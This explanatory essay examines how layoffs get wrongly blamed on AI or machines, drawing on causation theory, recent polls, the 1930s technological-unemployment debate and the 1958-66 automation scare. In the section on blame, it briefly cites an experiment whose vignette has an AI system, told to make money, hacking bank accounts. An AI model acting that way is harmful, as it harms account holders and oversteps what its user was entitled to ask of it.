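# Blaming AI for Job Losses It Did Not Cause: Evidence and Consequences for Technology Policy

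## What it means to blame the wrong cause for a layoff

Employers lay people off for many reasons, including falling sales, higher borrowing costs, tariffs that raise the price of parts, and hiring too many people in a good year. Sometimes the reason is automation, the use of machines or software, including artificial intelligence (AI), for tasks that people did before. Employers, workers, journalists and politicians sometimes blame layoffs on the wrong cause. Many Americans blamed machines for mass unemployment in the 1930s and again around 1960, and many have blamed AI since 2022.

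People may blame AI for job losses that an economic slump caused, or make the opposite mistake. Governments choose remedies partly based on what they think the cause is, so either mistake can affect the laws they pass.

Two American polls from 2026 illustrate how hard it is to judge AI's role in layoffs from opinion alone. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of people aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* describes a Gallup survey that asked people out of work because of a layoff to give the main reason in their own words, and 1% named AI or automation. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things.

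### The counterfactual test

To decide whether one thing caused another, people usually start by asking whether the second would have happened without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the modern form of this idea to David Lewis, who held that a cause makes a difference, and that this must be "a difference from what would have happened without it". Courts in the English-speaking world apply a similar "but-for" test, asking whether the victim would have come to the same harm but for the defendant's act. For a layoff, the question is whether the job would have been lost without AI. If it would have been, calling AI the main cause is a misattribution, which means naming something as the main cause of a job loss that would have happened without it.

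Suppose a furniture maker cuts 100 jobs. Orders have fallen, and 60 of the jobs would have gone for that reason alone. Another 25 belong to people the firm hired during a boom two years earlier for work that never came. The last 15 are in invoicing and customer service, where new AI software now does the work. Without the software the firm would have cut 85 jobs, so AI caused 15 of the losses. It is fair to call the slump the main cause of the layoff.

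In another version of this example, better software can do the work of 75 people, the 60 and the 15 combined, and a deeper slump cuts orders enough to leave the same 75 with nothing to do. The 25 surplus hires still lose their jobs.

| What did not happen | Jobs cut, first version | Jobs cut, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing left out | 100 | 100 |
| The fall in orders | 40 | 100 |
| The software | 85 | 100 |
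| Both | 25 | 25 |

In the second version, restoring the orders would save no jobs because the software would still be in place, and withholding the software would save none because the orders would still be gone. Applied strictly, the test implies that neither caused any job losses, although together they caused 75.

The same puzzle arises in law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts refuse to conclude that neither fire was the cause. One well-known solution counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring about the result. On that definition, the slump and the software both caused the 75 losses, so there is no single cause. Timing can single one out. If orders collapsed in March and the firm cut the jobs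 at once, with the software due only in September, then the slump caused the losses, just as a fire that destroys the house before a second fire arrives is the cause, even though the software would have ended those jobs half a year later.

A split such as 60, 25 and 15 therefore makes sense only where each job loss had a separate cause. Epidemiologists meet the same difficulty when they estimate what percentage of a disease is due to smoking or genes. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* draws on a distinction between excess cases, which would not have occurred without the factor, and etiologic cases, in which the factor played a part. In the second version of the furniture example, the software accounts for no excess losses but played a part in 75 losses.

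Both counts are useful, for different purposes. Suzuki (2025), in *Unraveling Causality*, distinguishes asking "what if?" from asking "why does it happen?". A legislator who wants to know what a ban would achieve needs to ask "what if?". But a researcher who asks only that can be misled. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, point out that when causes are redundant, a true cause of disease may appear not to be one. Comparing furniture makers with and without the software during the slump would show equal cuts and no effect of AI, while the same comparison in a boom would show an effect of 75 jobs.

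The phrase "without AI" is also vague. It could mean that the firm had not bought AI software, or that nobody had the technology. The difference is large for a translation agency that never bought any AI but may have lost orders because its customers now use a free translation program. In that case AI caused the agency's layoffs, although its managers would see only a fall in demand.

### Cause, blame and fear

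A worker at the furniture firm may know that the slump cost her the job and still blame the chief executive, perhaps for hiring recklessly two years earlier. She has made no factual mistake, because blame is a moral judgement and can differ from a belief about causes.

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe the steps by which people come to blame someone. They notice an event that breaks a norm and look for an agent, a person or group, who caused it. If they find none, they may feel angry or worried, but they have nobody to blame. If they find one, they ask whether the agent acted on purpose. They weigh the agent's reasons if the act was deliberate, and otherwise ask whether the agent should and could have prevented the harm. A software purchase is probably easier to blame for a layoff than a fall in orders, whatever each contributed to the loss, because a manager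 signed the contract and a company sold the product, while a fall in orders has no obvious agent.

People will also blame the software itself. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the system 80 and the user 42 as causes of the harm, and 78 and 45 for blame. An invoicing program is very different from a system that hacks bank accounts, so this is weak evidence about layoffs. It does suggest that people can blame a program in the way that Malle and colleagues' theory reserves for a person or group. Blame may also affect beliefs about causes, since *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to their theory, treats the two as parts of one process in which each influences the other.

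Every event depends on many conditions, so people have to choose among causes even when they don't want to blame anyone. Suppose a gardener fails to water someone's flowers and they die. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, but most people name only the gardener as the cause. One explanation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses is that people pick out what departs from the normal or expected. New software departs from the normal in a way that a poor quarter does not. If that is why AI draws attention now, the effect should fade as AI becomes ordinary, and people may then overlook it as a cause.

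Fear of AI job losses is about losses that have not happened yet. For *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026), Verasight asked people whether they agreed with a statement about the next ten years, and someone who agrees may consistently think that AI has not yet caused any job losses. Blue Rose Research (2026) polled 6,594 people in March and reported that voters were concerned about AI job losses but did not see them as an immediate threat. Such forecasts can be wrong even when they come from inside companies. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The share expecting a reduction in the following year then rose to 39%.

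The two polls from the start of the section are both about cause, but they count different people. Axios asked about respondents and everyone they know. If one worker in 160 has lost a job to AI and the losses fall at random, a young American who knows fifty workers has about a 27% chance of knowing at least one who lost a job that way. A large share of people can therefore truthfully report such a case even when only a small share of jobs has been lost to AI. Gallup's 1% is a share of laid-off people who are still out of work, and it depends on what they know about their employer's reasons.

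### The two errors

In the first version of the furniture example, an executive who attributes all 100 cuts to AI is wrong about 85 of them, and a minister who attributes them all to the business cycle is wrong about 15. Which error is larger depends on the mix of causes. If software had caused 70 of the cuts and the slump 30, the minister would be wrong about 70 and the executive about 30.

Employers sometimes have an interest in blaming AI for a layoff it did not cause, because doing so can make ordinary cost-cutting look like foresight. This practice is called AI washing. In February, Fortune (2026) judged that two of the year's biggest rounds of cuts up to then, 14,000 jobs at Amazon and 1,700 at the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, did not appear to come directly from automation and looked more like healthy companies trimming corporate bloat. A layoff counts as an AI-attributed cut when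 the employer's announcement names AI, so the announcement is direct evidence of what the employer wished to convey and only indirect evidence of the cause.

The second error leaves less evidence. Many of the laid-off workers Gallup surveyed gave restructuring, cost-cutting or the removal of their role as the reason, and James and Pendell warn that such answers may conceal AI's influence on decisions that managers never explained. A clerk who loses their job in a "reorganisation" may never learn that the reorganisation followed a software purchase.

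### Borderline cases

Some layoffs pass the counterfactual test even though no machine has taken over the work, because managers expect AI to do it later. The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, reported that American executives saw little effect of AI on employment to date but expected it to lower headcount by 1.2% over three years. If a firm dismisses 15 clerks in January because its managers think software will do their work by December, it has cut jobs that it would otherwise have kept. AI, or at least a belief about AI, caused those losses, but no automation has taken place. The belief may be wrong. Graham, one of the researchers behind a survey of chief financial officers, called the productivity gains that executives report more a wish than a realised fact (Fortune, 2026). The cuts can also make the forecast less likely to come true. Researchers writing in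 Fortune (2026) found that layoffs in the name of AI investment make employees feel worse about AI, and that those feelings are among the best predictors of whether AI raises a firm's productivity. It is hard for outsiders to tell an honest but mistaken forecast from AI washing, because the firm may issue the same press release in either case.

Firms also cut staff to pay for AI. Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) reported that Meta would dismiss roughly 8,000 people while spending record sums on data centres and other equipment. In the staff memo, quoted by Fortune (2026), Meta gave as reasons greater efficiency and the need "to offset the other investments we're making". Some of the 8,000 would presumably have kept their jobs had Meta spent less on AI, but the memo does not show how many, since the company was seeking efficiency anyway. A tax on software that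 replaces workers would not affect a cut like this one, where AI spending competes with wages for the same budget, but more expensive data centres might.

Meta also decided not to fill 6,000 open roles, which cut jobs without laying anyone off. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms, examined this way of cutting jobs. The managers stated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring one more entry-level employee for a hypothetical vacancy. They were more willing to do so for standardised tasks than for complex ones, and the availability of AI also reduced their plans to hire experienced staff. Because these are stated intentions about a hypothetical vacancy, they are better evidence of which way managers lean than of how strongly.

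A count of layoffs would miss some of the work people lose to AI, and how much it misses depends on the circumstances. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a small labour market in which AI workers cost 70% of a human wage and apply for the same posts as people. Their arrival lowered human employment by 12.2 workers. When the simulation made dismissal prohibitively expensive, employment still fell by 5.0 because AI workers kept filling vacancies, so about two fifths of the loss required no layoffs. Of the people whom firms did dismiss, 94% found work again at some point, but they competed with other job seekers, some of whom went without. The person AI keeps out of work may therefore not be the person whose job it took. An applicant who loses out in this way has no employer to blame and no dismissal notice to show a researcher.

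### From a job loss to a law

A lost job can lead to a new law in several steps. Someone explains the loss, people accept the explanation, they or their representatives demand a policy that fits it, and the policy, if adopted, helps or fails. The sequence can stop at any point. People may reject the explanation, or many may believe it without making a demand that any legislature acts on.

The kind of explanation matters as well as its truth. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories* summarises the political scientist Deborah Stone's distinction between stories in which a problem comes about by accident or fate, like a flood, and stories in which someone knowingly does harm. An economic slump is easily described as accident or fate. When an employer attributes a layoff to its purchase of AI, the story includes a decision and a decision-maker, which gives legislators something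 to regulate.

Beliefs about causes shape support for policy because a proposal nearly always rests on a claim of fact. Suhay, Tenenbaum and Bartola (2022), in *Explanations for Inequality and Partisan Polarization in the U.S., 1980–2020*, argue that advocates of a law have to persuade others that it removes a harm or brings a benefit. In their survey data, Americans' beliefs about whether the economy rewards merit were correlated with their views on taxes and welfare, even after controlling for party. The correlation does not show which comes first, but they also cite experiments. People who read about individuals who were poor through no fault of their own became more supportive of liberal social policies, and players of a game that taught them about the obstacles of poverty became more favourable to redistribution. Researchers have since run similar experiments in which only the stated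 cause of a job loss varies.

People's political views can also shape what they blame for a layoff. Suhay and colleagues stress that partisans readily adopt their own side's explanations, so some voters may blame AI because they already favour regulating it, and others may blame tariffs because they dislike the president who imposed them. Correcting their beliefs about the cause would then do little to change the policy they want.

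Some remedies do not depend on knowing what caused a layoff. *How Citizens Think about National Issues* separates responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it, and a voter can want the government to help laid-off workers without having a view on why they lost their jobs. In the first version of the furniture example, a ban on the software saves 15 jobs, and a measure that restores the lost orders saves 60. In the second version, neither measure saves any jobs by itself. Unemployment pay reaches all 100 people in both versions.

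## The 1930s: machines blamed for the Great Depression

Field's *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) puts average unemployment in the United States at 3.2% in 1929. Share prices crashed that autumn, households and firms cut their spending, and thousands of banks failed over the next few years. Unemployment reached at least 25% in the winter of 1932–33, according to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*. Firms had bought little new equipment in the meantime, yet many Americans blamed machines for the lost jobs.

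The belief lasted partly because jobs came back slowly. Unemployment was still 14.3% in 1937 and 14.6% in 1940. The economist Michael Darby, who counted people on government work relief as employed, put the 1937 figure at 9.2%, still nearly three times the 1929 rate.

### Who blamed the machines

People blamed machines for unemployment before the Depression. *The Media is the Measure* (Alexopoulos and Cohen, 2009) cites the first report of the federal Bureau of Labor, which in 1886 named mechanization as the essential reason for unemployment in depressions. It also cites a New York Times article from February 1928 headed "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands", though unemployment that year was only about 4%. Alexopoulos and Cohen counted the newspaper's articles that used the phrase "technological unemployment", which means unemployment caused by machines replacing workers faster than new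 jobs appear. There were 13 in the 1920s, 355 in the 1930s and 63 in the 1940s.

Regular national opinion polls began only in the mid-1930s, so for the worst years of the slump, counts like these are a rough substitute. They measure what editors chose to print, and an article that mocked the idea counts as much as one that endorsed it.

The most dramatic version of the claim came from Technocracy, a movement that wanted engineers to run the country. Its leader, the consulting engineer Howard Scott, ran an "Energy Survey of North America" from Columbia University with a few dozen unemployed engineers, architects and draftsmen. Time's *Science* column reported their main finding that if factories returned to 1929 production, half of the 12 to 14 million people out of work would still be unemployed. The Technocrats also claimed that 100 men in fewer than a dozen plants could make all the bricks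 the country needed. By early 1933 perhaps a quarter of a million people belonged to Technocracy clubs. According to the encyclopedia entry *Technocracy Movement*, economists were scornful, and the movement had largely ended by the end of that year.

A more sober statement in *Unemployment in the United States* said that output per factory worker rose 52% between 1919 and 1929, and that rising production "actually took away 585,000 jobs". Even if that is right, 585,000 is less than 5% of the 12 to 14 million people out of work in 1932, and unemployment was very low in 1929, after most of those jobs had gone.

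President Roosevelt also blamed machines for some of the unemployment. Alexopoulos and Cohen quote him telling reporters in 1935 that a return to 1929 production would create jobs for only about 80% of the unemployed, because mechanization had made industry so much more efficient. Henry Wallace, his agriculture secretary, wrote in 1937 that many of the unemployed might never work again, since "machines and younger people have taken their places". Some people called for a "science holiday" to slow invention, according to the American Historical Association. The idea resembles current proposals to halt AI. Business leaders defended machinery, and Bix (2000) covers their defence in a chapter of *Inventing ourselves out of jobs* titled "The machine has been libeled".

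The Technocrats and Roosevelt both asked how many people it would take to produce what the country had produced in 1929. That question makes sense only if output could not rise much above the 1929 level.

### The thirty-hour week

In December 1932, Senator Hugo Black of Alabama introduced a bill to bar from interstate commerce goods made in workplaces where people worked more than six hours a day or five days a week. The American Federation of Labor, the main union federation, had drafted it, and Black hoped it would create 6 million jobs. The Senate passed it 53 to 30 on 6 April 1933, according to the encyclopedia entry *Thirty-Hour Week*.

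Fear of machines was one reason for the bill, but probably not the main one. According to *Black Thirty-Hour Bill*, some economists had argued in the 1920s that shorter hours would offset the jobs lost to new technology, and the Technocrats' claims added to concern about those losses, but most people saw the bill as a short-term measure against the slump. The preamble of the 1934 version, reprinted in EconoSpeak's *Thirty Hour Work Week Bill, 1934* (2009), complains of the "idleness of men and machines". Machines that had taken the workers' jobs should have been busy, so their idleness suggests that the factories lacked customers.

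The bill would have spread the existing work among more people without adding to it. Three people working 40 hours a week at 50 cents an hour earn $60 in total. If the law cuts the week to 30 hours and the firm hires a fourth person to make up the time, the four still earn $60 in total, so they can buy no more than the three could. Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's labour secretary, made the related objection in an oral history published by Columbia University Libraries (2006) that the bill limited everyone to 30 hours and set no minimum wage. A worker who had barely managed on 40 hours' pay would have had to live on 30 hours' pay.

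According to The Spokesman-Review's *A nationwide 30-hour workweek*, Roosevelt supported the idea for a while and privately offered business leaders gentler treatment on antitrust if they shortened the week voluntarily. He also had doubts, and the bill stayed in House committees for five years. Black brought a version back in 1935, and opponents on the Senate Judiciary Committee set out their objections in a minority statement in its report, *Thirty-Hour Work Week*. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set national limits on hours but did not include the thirty-hour week.

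### Machine limits in the recovery codes

In June 1933 Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act instead. The act let each industry draw up a "code of fair competition" covering wages, hours and trade practices, which became law once the president approved it. A new agency, the National Recovery Administration, supervised the codes.

Some of these codes restricted machines directly. Alexopoulos and Cohen cite a July 1934 New York Times report that 36 of 280 codes limited new machinery or added capacity. The steel code prohibited expansion. Most of the others, including those for cement, glass, lace and ice, required a firm to get the approval or recommendation of the code authority, a committee drawn largely from the industry itself. An established manufacturer on such a committee had good reason to refuse a competitor's new plant, whether or not the plant would have saved labour.

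The cotton textile code, the first to take effect, limited each worker to 40 hours a week and most productive machinery to 80, enough for two shifts. The mills' trade association drafted the code, and its members had long complained that running mills at night produced more cloth than they could sell at a profit. According to a National Recovery Administration document on the code's amendments, representatives of the thread industry applied for an order extending its basic provisions to them, and a further amendment put the machinery for mercerized yarn under the same 80-hour limit.

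Under the code, a mill that had run two shifts of 55 hours a week ran its machines for 80 hours instead of 110, so it made 27% less cloth while keeping both crews. If customers still wanted the missing cloth, mills with idle spindles could hire people to make it. Those jobs came from the shorter working week, so a limit on workers' hours alone would also have created them. The cap on machine hours mainly stopped the mill from adding a third shift, which would have needed a third crew.

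The limits on machine hours grew tighter when cloth sold badly. The National Recovery Administration's *Codes of Fair Competition* list orders that cut the hours further, including temporary cuts for particular products such as wide bed sheeting. If such an order reduces machine time from 80 hours to 60, the workers who tend the machines lose a quarter of their paid hours. This suggests that the limits were meant to support the price of cloth rather than to protect workers from labour-saving machines.

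The limits also conflicted with the Act's stated aims. In its report *National Industrial Recovery Bill*, the Senate Finance Committee added the fullest possible use of existing capacity to the bill's declared policy, to avoid undue restriction of production.

The clearest before-and-after comparison is for industry as a whole. Econlib's *NIRA redux* reports that industrial production rose 57% between March and July 1933, was below that July peak in May 1935, and then grew quickly after the Supreme Court struck down the Act. It attributes the lack of growth under the Act to the high wages that the codes imposed. The July peak may exaggerate the contrast, though, because manufacturers had a reason to produce early, before the codes raised their costs.

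Economists still disagree about the codes' effect on jobs. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian argue that they slowed the recovery by letting firms form cartels and by giving unions more bargaining power over wages. Gauti Eggertsson replies that policies that push prices up can help when prices are falling and interest rates are already at zero. Alexopoulos and Cohen side with Cole and Ohanian because jobs recovered slowly even though technology was raising employment. Their evidence is indirect, since they do not measure the effect of the codes.

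### What the inquiries found

The government also paid researchers to test the claim. In 1935 Harry Hopkins, the head of the Works Progress Administration (WPA), a federal agency that hired unemployed people for public projects, set up the National Research Project. The project started from the conviction that machines had displaced the unemployed. *The Research Program of the National Research Project* (Weintraub and Kaplan, 1937) presented its plans alongside papers on farming, mining, the railways and the effect of coal-loading machines on jobs in one West Virginia coalfield.

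The Project's reports supported part of the claim. According to Alexopoulos and Cohen, they found a number of cases in which new mechanical equipment displaced workers at the firm that installed it. But the researchers warned against applying such results to the whole economy, because a study of one plant misses the people who build and repair the new machines. A survey for the NBER, a private research institute, also distinguished between whether a machine puts a particular worker out of a job for a time and whether there was convincing evidence of a permanent rise in unemployment.

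Congress returned to the subject through the Temporary National Economic Committee, which it had created in 1938 to study the concentration of economic power. Testimony by two WPA officials, Corrington Gill and David Weintraub, became Gill's *Unemployment and technological change* (1940), and the committee commissioned a monograph by Lorwin and Blair (1941), *Technology in our Economy*. Unemployment still averaged 14.6% in 1940.

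A history of the debate quoted by EconoSpeak (2014) identifies three periods of agreement among economists about whether workers displaced by machines would find new jobs. In the late 1920s, most held that machines make goods cheaper, which leaves buyers with money to spend on other things and creates jobs elsewhere. From 1933 to 1940, they argued that flexible prices and wages would bring displaced workers back into jobs. In the early 1940s, following Keynes, they concluded that nothing in the economy guaranteed new jobs for these workers. In this view, machines can cause lasting unemployment, but only if total spending fails to keep pace with what workers and machines can produce.

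### How much of the slow recovery could machines explain?

The people who blamed machines were right that productivity was rising quickly. The economic historian Alexander Field argues that 1929–41 was the most technologically progressive period of its length in American history. He points to electric motors in factories, new roads and bridges, and industrial research, which employed 10,918 people in manufacturing in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. By 1941 about as many people were working as in 1929, yet they produced 33 to 40% more, depending on the method of measurement, according to a review of Field's book (Econlib, 2011).

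The Technocrats' arithmetic was less absurd than their critics supposed. Field's figures, taken from the economist John Kendrick, show that output per hour outside farming grew by 2.35% a year between 1929 and 1941. If it had grown at that rate from 1929 to 1932, returning to 1929 output would have taken about 7% less labour and left roughly a tenth of the labour force unemployed. The Technocrats' claim implied about an eighth. But as Alexopoulos and Cohen point out, measured productivity fell in the first years of the Depression, so machines cannot account for the jump in unemployment to 25%. By the test in the previous section, naming machines as the main cause of that jump was a misattribution.

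The later 1930s are a harder case because output recovered faster than jobs. *Technology and Livelihood*, by Fledderus and Van Kleeck, connects the spread of the phrase "technological unemployment" with that lag between 1933 and 1937. The part machines played cannot be estimated by calculating how many people it would have taken to produce the output of 1941 at the productivity of 1929. That calculation holds output fixed, but the country could not have produced that much without the rise in productivity. The calculation gives about a third more people than were working, or nearly 120% of the labour force, which would make machines responsible for more than all of the unemployment.

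Output per hour grew by 2.27% a year between 1919 and 1929, almost as fast as in the following twelve years, yet unemployment was only 3.2% at the end of the decade. By 1941, the slightly faster growth after 1929 added up to a difference of about 1% of working hours. If the economy could absorb the productivity growth of the 1920s, the extra growth of the 1930s explains very little of the unemployment that remained.

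That estimate depends on the data. Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, now puts the growth of output per hour in 1929–41 at almost 3% a year, probably because later revisions raised the estimates of output. Comparing this with the old figure for the 1920s would increase the gap to about 9% of hours, nearly as large as the whole unemployment rate of 1941. It is not sound to compare a revised figure with an unrevised one, but given this range, the evidence does not rule out a role for productivity.

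The slump itself caused some of the productivity growth. Field describes railways that could not raise money for new equipment and so reorganised to get more from what they had. The slump also closed some of the least efficient car factories, which raised the industry's average productivity without any new machines. In such cases, the fall in demand came before the labour savings. Field has argued elsewhere that the main obstacle to recovery was in construction, where workers lost their jobs when people stopped building.

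Alexopoulos and Cohen tested statistically whether new technology reduced employment. They counted the new technology books catalogued by the Library of Congress each year from 1909 to 1949, reasoning that publishers bring out manuals when an innovation reaches the market, and checked what happened to employment after an unexpected rise in titles. They found no sign that new technology reduced it. Electrical and car technology tended to raise employment, while new manufacturing machinery had little effect, perhaps because the jobs it created offset those it destroyed.

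The study has only about forty annual observations. Electrical titles also fell sharply from 1929 to 1932 and then recovered, much as employment did, so the slump may have caused some of the link between them. The result is stronger evidence against large job losses than for job gains.

### What the war showed

From 1940 the government spent heavily on arms. Military spending rose from $6.3 billion in 1941 to $63.4 billion in 1943, and Field credits it with closing the gap between what the economy was producing and what it could produce. The number of people in relief jobs fell from well over 3 million in the fiscal year 1939 to 271,000 in 1943, according to WPA (1943), the agency's final report. By the middle of 1943 firms were short of workers, and they had presumably hired some of the people Wallace had expected never to work again.

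The change surprised people who had come to think of mass unemployment as permanent. As the boom began, Time magazine wrote that it "threatened to abolish unemployment until peace brings the next depression".

The war years are an imperfect test, because the armed forces took millions of people out of the civilian labour market and had 12.1 million on active duty in 1945. Manufacturing productivity also fell between 1941 and 1945 as factories switched to unfamiliar products, so someone who blamed machines could argue that jobs returned because production had become less efficient. Neither objection applies to 1948, when most of the soldiers had come home and output per hour was well above its 1941 level.

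| Year | Unemployment | Output per hour outside farming (1929 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 3.2% | 100 |
| 1941 | 9.9% | 132 |
| 1948 | 3.8% | 149 |

An hour of work produced about 50% more in 1948 than in 1929, yet unemployment was nearly the same. The Technocrats and Roosevelt had been right that producing as much as in 1929 would no longer employ everyone, but by 1948 Americans were buying far more than they had in 1929.

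The economists' debate ended with full employment and the spread of Keynes's ideas about how to maintain it. According to Econlib's notes on Bix's book, Americans largely dropped the issue after 1940. They returned to it in the late 1950s, when unemployment rose again.

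## The automation scare of 1958 to 1966

Unemployment in the United States was 2.9% in 1953, the year the Korean War ended. It averaged 6.8% in the recession year of 1958 and 6.7% in 1961, and each recovery ended with more people out of work than the one before. In October 1963, more than two years after the second recession ended, the rate was still 5.6%.

Companies were installing computers and self-regulating machines in these years, and many people linked them to job losses. In *Confronting Automation*, the historian Andrew Meade McGee describes an "automation panic" in the press and among the public by the mid-1960s. *Toward Full Employment*, a 1963 editorial in The Harvard Crimson, criticized government economists for treating automation as an aberration rather than as the basic condition of future growth.

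Machines had removed many jobs. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, which Congress had set up, reported in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) that the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million between 1947 and 1964, while farm output kept growing. Employment in coal mining fell by 46% in seven years. But people who leave farms and mines can find other work if there is enough of it, so these losses do not by themselves explain why the national unemployment rate stayed high.

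### Skills or spending

Economists who blamed unemployment on lasting changes in the economy became known as structuralists. One of the most prominent was Charles Killingsworth of Michigan State University. Looking back in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (1979), he defined structural unemployment as joblessness, usually long-term, that results from basic changes such as new technology or the decline or relocation of industries. Automation was therefore only part of his explanation. He argued that the decline of farming and the growth of education, health care and research had "twisted" the demand for labour, so that employers wanted fewer workers with little schooling and more with a lot. In his view, most workers had adapted, but not fast enough. His evidence was that unemployment had been rising among the less educated while it fell among the better educated.

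If he was right, extra spending would run into shortages of skilled workers and push up prices before unemployment fell to 4%. William McChesney Martin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, held a similar view. According to Time's *Two Kinds of Unemployment*, he recommended retraining in 1961 and warned that massive stimulus would cause inflation.

President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, led by Walter Heller, blamed weak spending, as did Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked on its staff. The Council attributed the incomplete recoveries to "fiscal drag". Under a progressive income tax, tax revenue rises faster than incomes. If government spending does not keep up, the government takes more and more purchasing power out of the economy, and the recovery stalls. In its 1962 report the Council estimated that the country was producing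 $40 billion a year less than it would at full employment, a figure the Tax Foundation thought might be too high.

Economists who blamed weak business disagreed about whether the government should act. Arthur Burns, who had been President Eisenhower's chief economic adviser, thought most of the unemployment was cyclical, and Time's *The Unemployables* reported his forecast that it would drop to 4% within 15 to 18 months if the upturn was good. Heller thought the economy needed a push, and told a Senate committee in October 1963 that a large tax cut would bring unemployment down to 4% by itself. The Council also predicted that the groups and places with the highest unemployment would gain the most.

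Both sides could explain the high unemployment of less educated workers, so it could not settle the dispute. The Commission later compared the labour market to a queue in which employers start with the applicants they find most attractive. When there are many applicants, employers often use schooling to choose among them, even for jobs that don't need it. A shortage of spending therefore leaves the least educated out of work, just as a shortage of skills does. The two explanations differ over what happens when spending rises. If the Council was right, employers should hire further down the queue, but if the people at the end could not do the work, employers should stop before reaching them.

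The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. Killingsworth accepted part of the fiscal drag argument, and the Council accepted that structural change put people out of work but saw no sign that this had increased since the war. Killingsworth also complained that the best-known refutation of his view, a 1961 study by congressional staff, tested a claim that no structuralist had made. The study found that unemployment in 1960 among most groups of workers vulnerable to new technology was lower than the experience of 1948–57 would have predicted. But it assumed structuralists believed that demand had been adequate since 1957, which Killingsworth had never said.

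### A training law, then a tax cut

The government tried the structuralists' remedy first. According to Kremen's *MDTA*, a Labor Department history, Kennedy sent Congress a bill in May 1961 to retrain thousands of workers who had lost their jobs to automation and technological change. He signed it in March 1962 as the Manpower Development and Training Act. One of the duties in *Public Law 87-415* (1962) is to spread information about preventing "undesirable manpower effects from automation". A summary from the time, *The Manpower Development And Training Act Of 1962*, puts the authorised spending at $435 million. In his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Manpower Development and Training Act*, Kennedy called the act the first in a series of employment programmes.

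Automation was the reason for the law, but the programme served unemployed and underemployed people in general, so the wrong diagnosis did not make it useless. According to the Congressional Research Service (1983), it first concentrated on experienced workers displaced by automation, then turned towards minority groups as unemployment fell among white men. That shift is roughly what one would expect if many of the experienced workers had needed job openings more than new skills. The training still seems to have been worthwhile, since the Commission cited studies finding that its economic returns alone covered its cost.

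The Council argued that training could not reduce unemployment much while spending was too low, though it did not oppose training. If ten people apply for six jobs, training one of them may change who is left out, but four people will still be without work.

Congress passed the tax cut early in 1964. It was worth about $13 billion, roughly 100 times the $130 million that the training act was receiving when the Council argued for the cut.

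### The Triple Revolution

Some people thought that neither policy could work. In March 1964, a few weeks after the tax cut, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Johnson a memorandum whose signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and Michael Harrington, a well-known writer on poverty. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The signers expected cybernation to produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour.

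The signers argued that if machines did the work, people would lose the wages they needed to buy what the machines made, and unsold goods would lead to still more layoffs. They therefore wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked.

Their estimate of the missing demand was close to Heller's. They thought output had to grow by $30 billion a year just to stop unemployment from rising, and by another $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable rate. But they doubted that any government could raise spending by that much. They also did not expect private firms to create a significant number of jobs in the coming years, and called promises of work a "cruel and dangerous hoax" on people whose age or lack of education made them vulnerable.

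One of the signers, the union research director Ben Seligman, gave a more specific argument in Commentary's *Automation and the State*. Output had recently grown by as much as 6% a year, he wrote, without creating jobs for the people who needed them most. Car, steel, clothing and food companies sold to mature markets, and automation let them meet normal sales growth with fewer workers. This is a good reason to expect few new jobs in those industries, but it does not show that the workers could not find jobs elsewhere, which depends on how much people spend on other goods and services.

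The White House replied that it would give the memorandum thoughtful consideration.

### What happened when spending rose

Unemployment was 5.4% when Congress cut taxes and still about 5% at the end of 1964. It then fell faster than the Council had predicted, to 4.1% at the end of 1965, and averaged 3.8% in 1966. Employment rose by 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965, up from an average of 1.1 million a year since 1960.

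| Schooling | Before | After | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the first rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years or less | 7.6% | 5.9% | 1.7 | 22% |
| High school only | 4.8% | 4.1% | 0.7 | 15% |
| College degree | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.1 | 7% |

The least educated gained most by either measure, as the Council had predicted. Killingsworth had doubted that more spending would create many more jobs for low-skilled workers than for high-skilled ones. The figures cover only one year. An unemployment rate can also fall because people stop looking for work, but jobs grew so rapidly that this probably doesn't explain most of the change.

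His warning about prices holds up somewhat better. The Commission saw the beginnings of inflationary pressure at 4% unemployment, but he was wrong to expect that employers would run out of workers before unemployment fell that far.

### The war and the draft

Many economists treated the low unemployment of the late 1960s as final proof that the structuralists had been wrong. Killingsworth replied that they had credited the tax cut with everything that happened after it. The monthly rate reached a low of 3.3% early in 1969, 2.1 points below the rate when Congress cut taxes. By his estimates, 1.6 of the 2.1 points had other causes:

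- The Vietnam War took young men out of the civilian labour force and led others to enrol as full-time students, which lowered the rate by 0.9 points.
- From 1965, the official statistics counted people in certain government work and training programmes as employed, and the programmes grew. This lowered it by 0.5 points.
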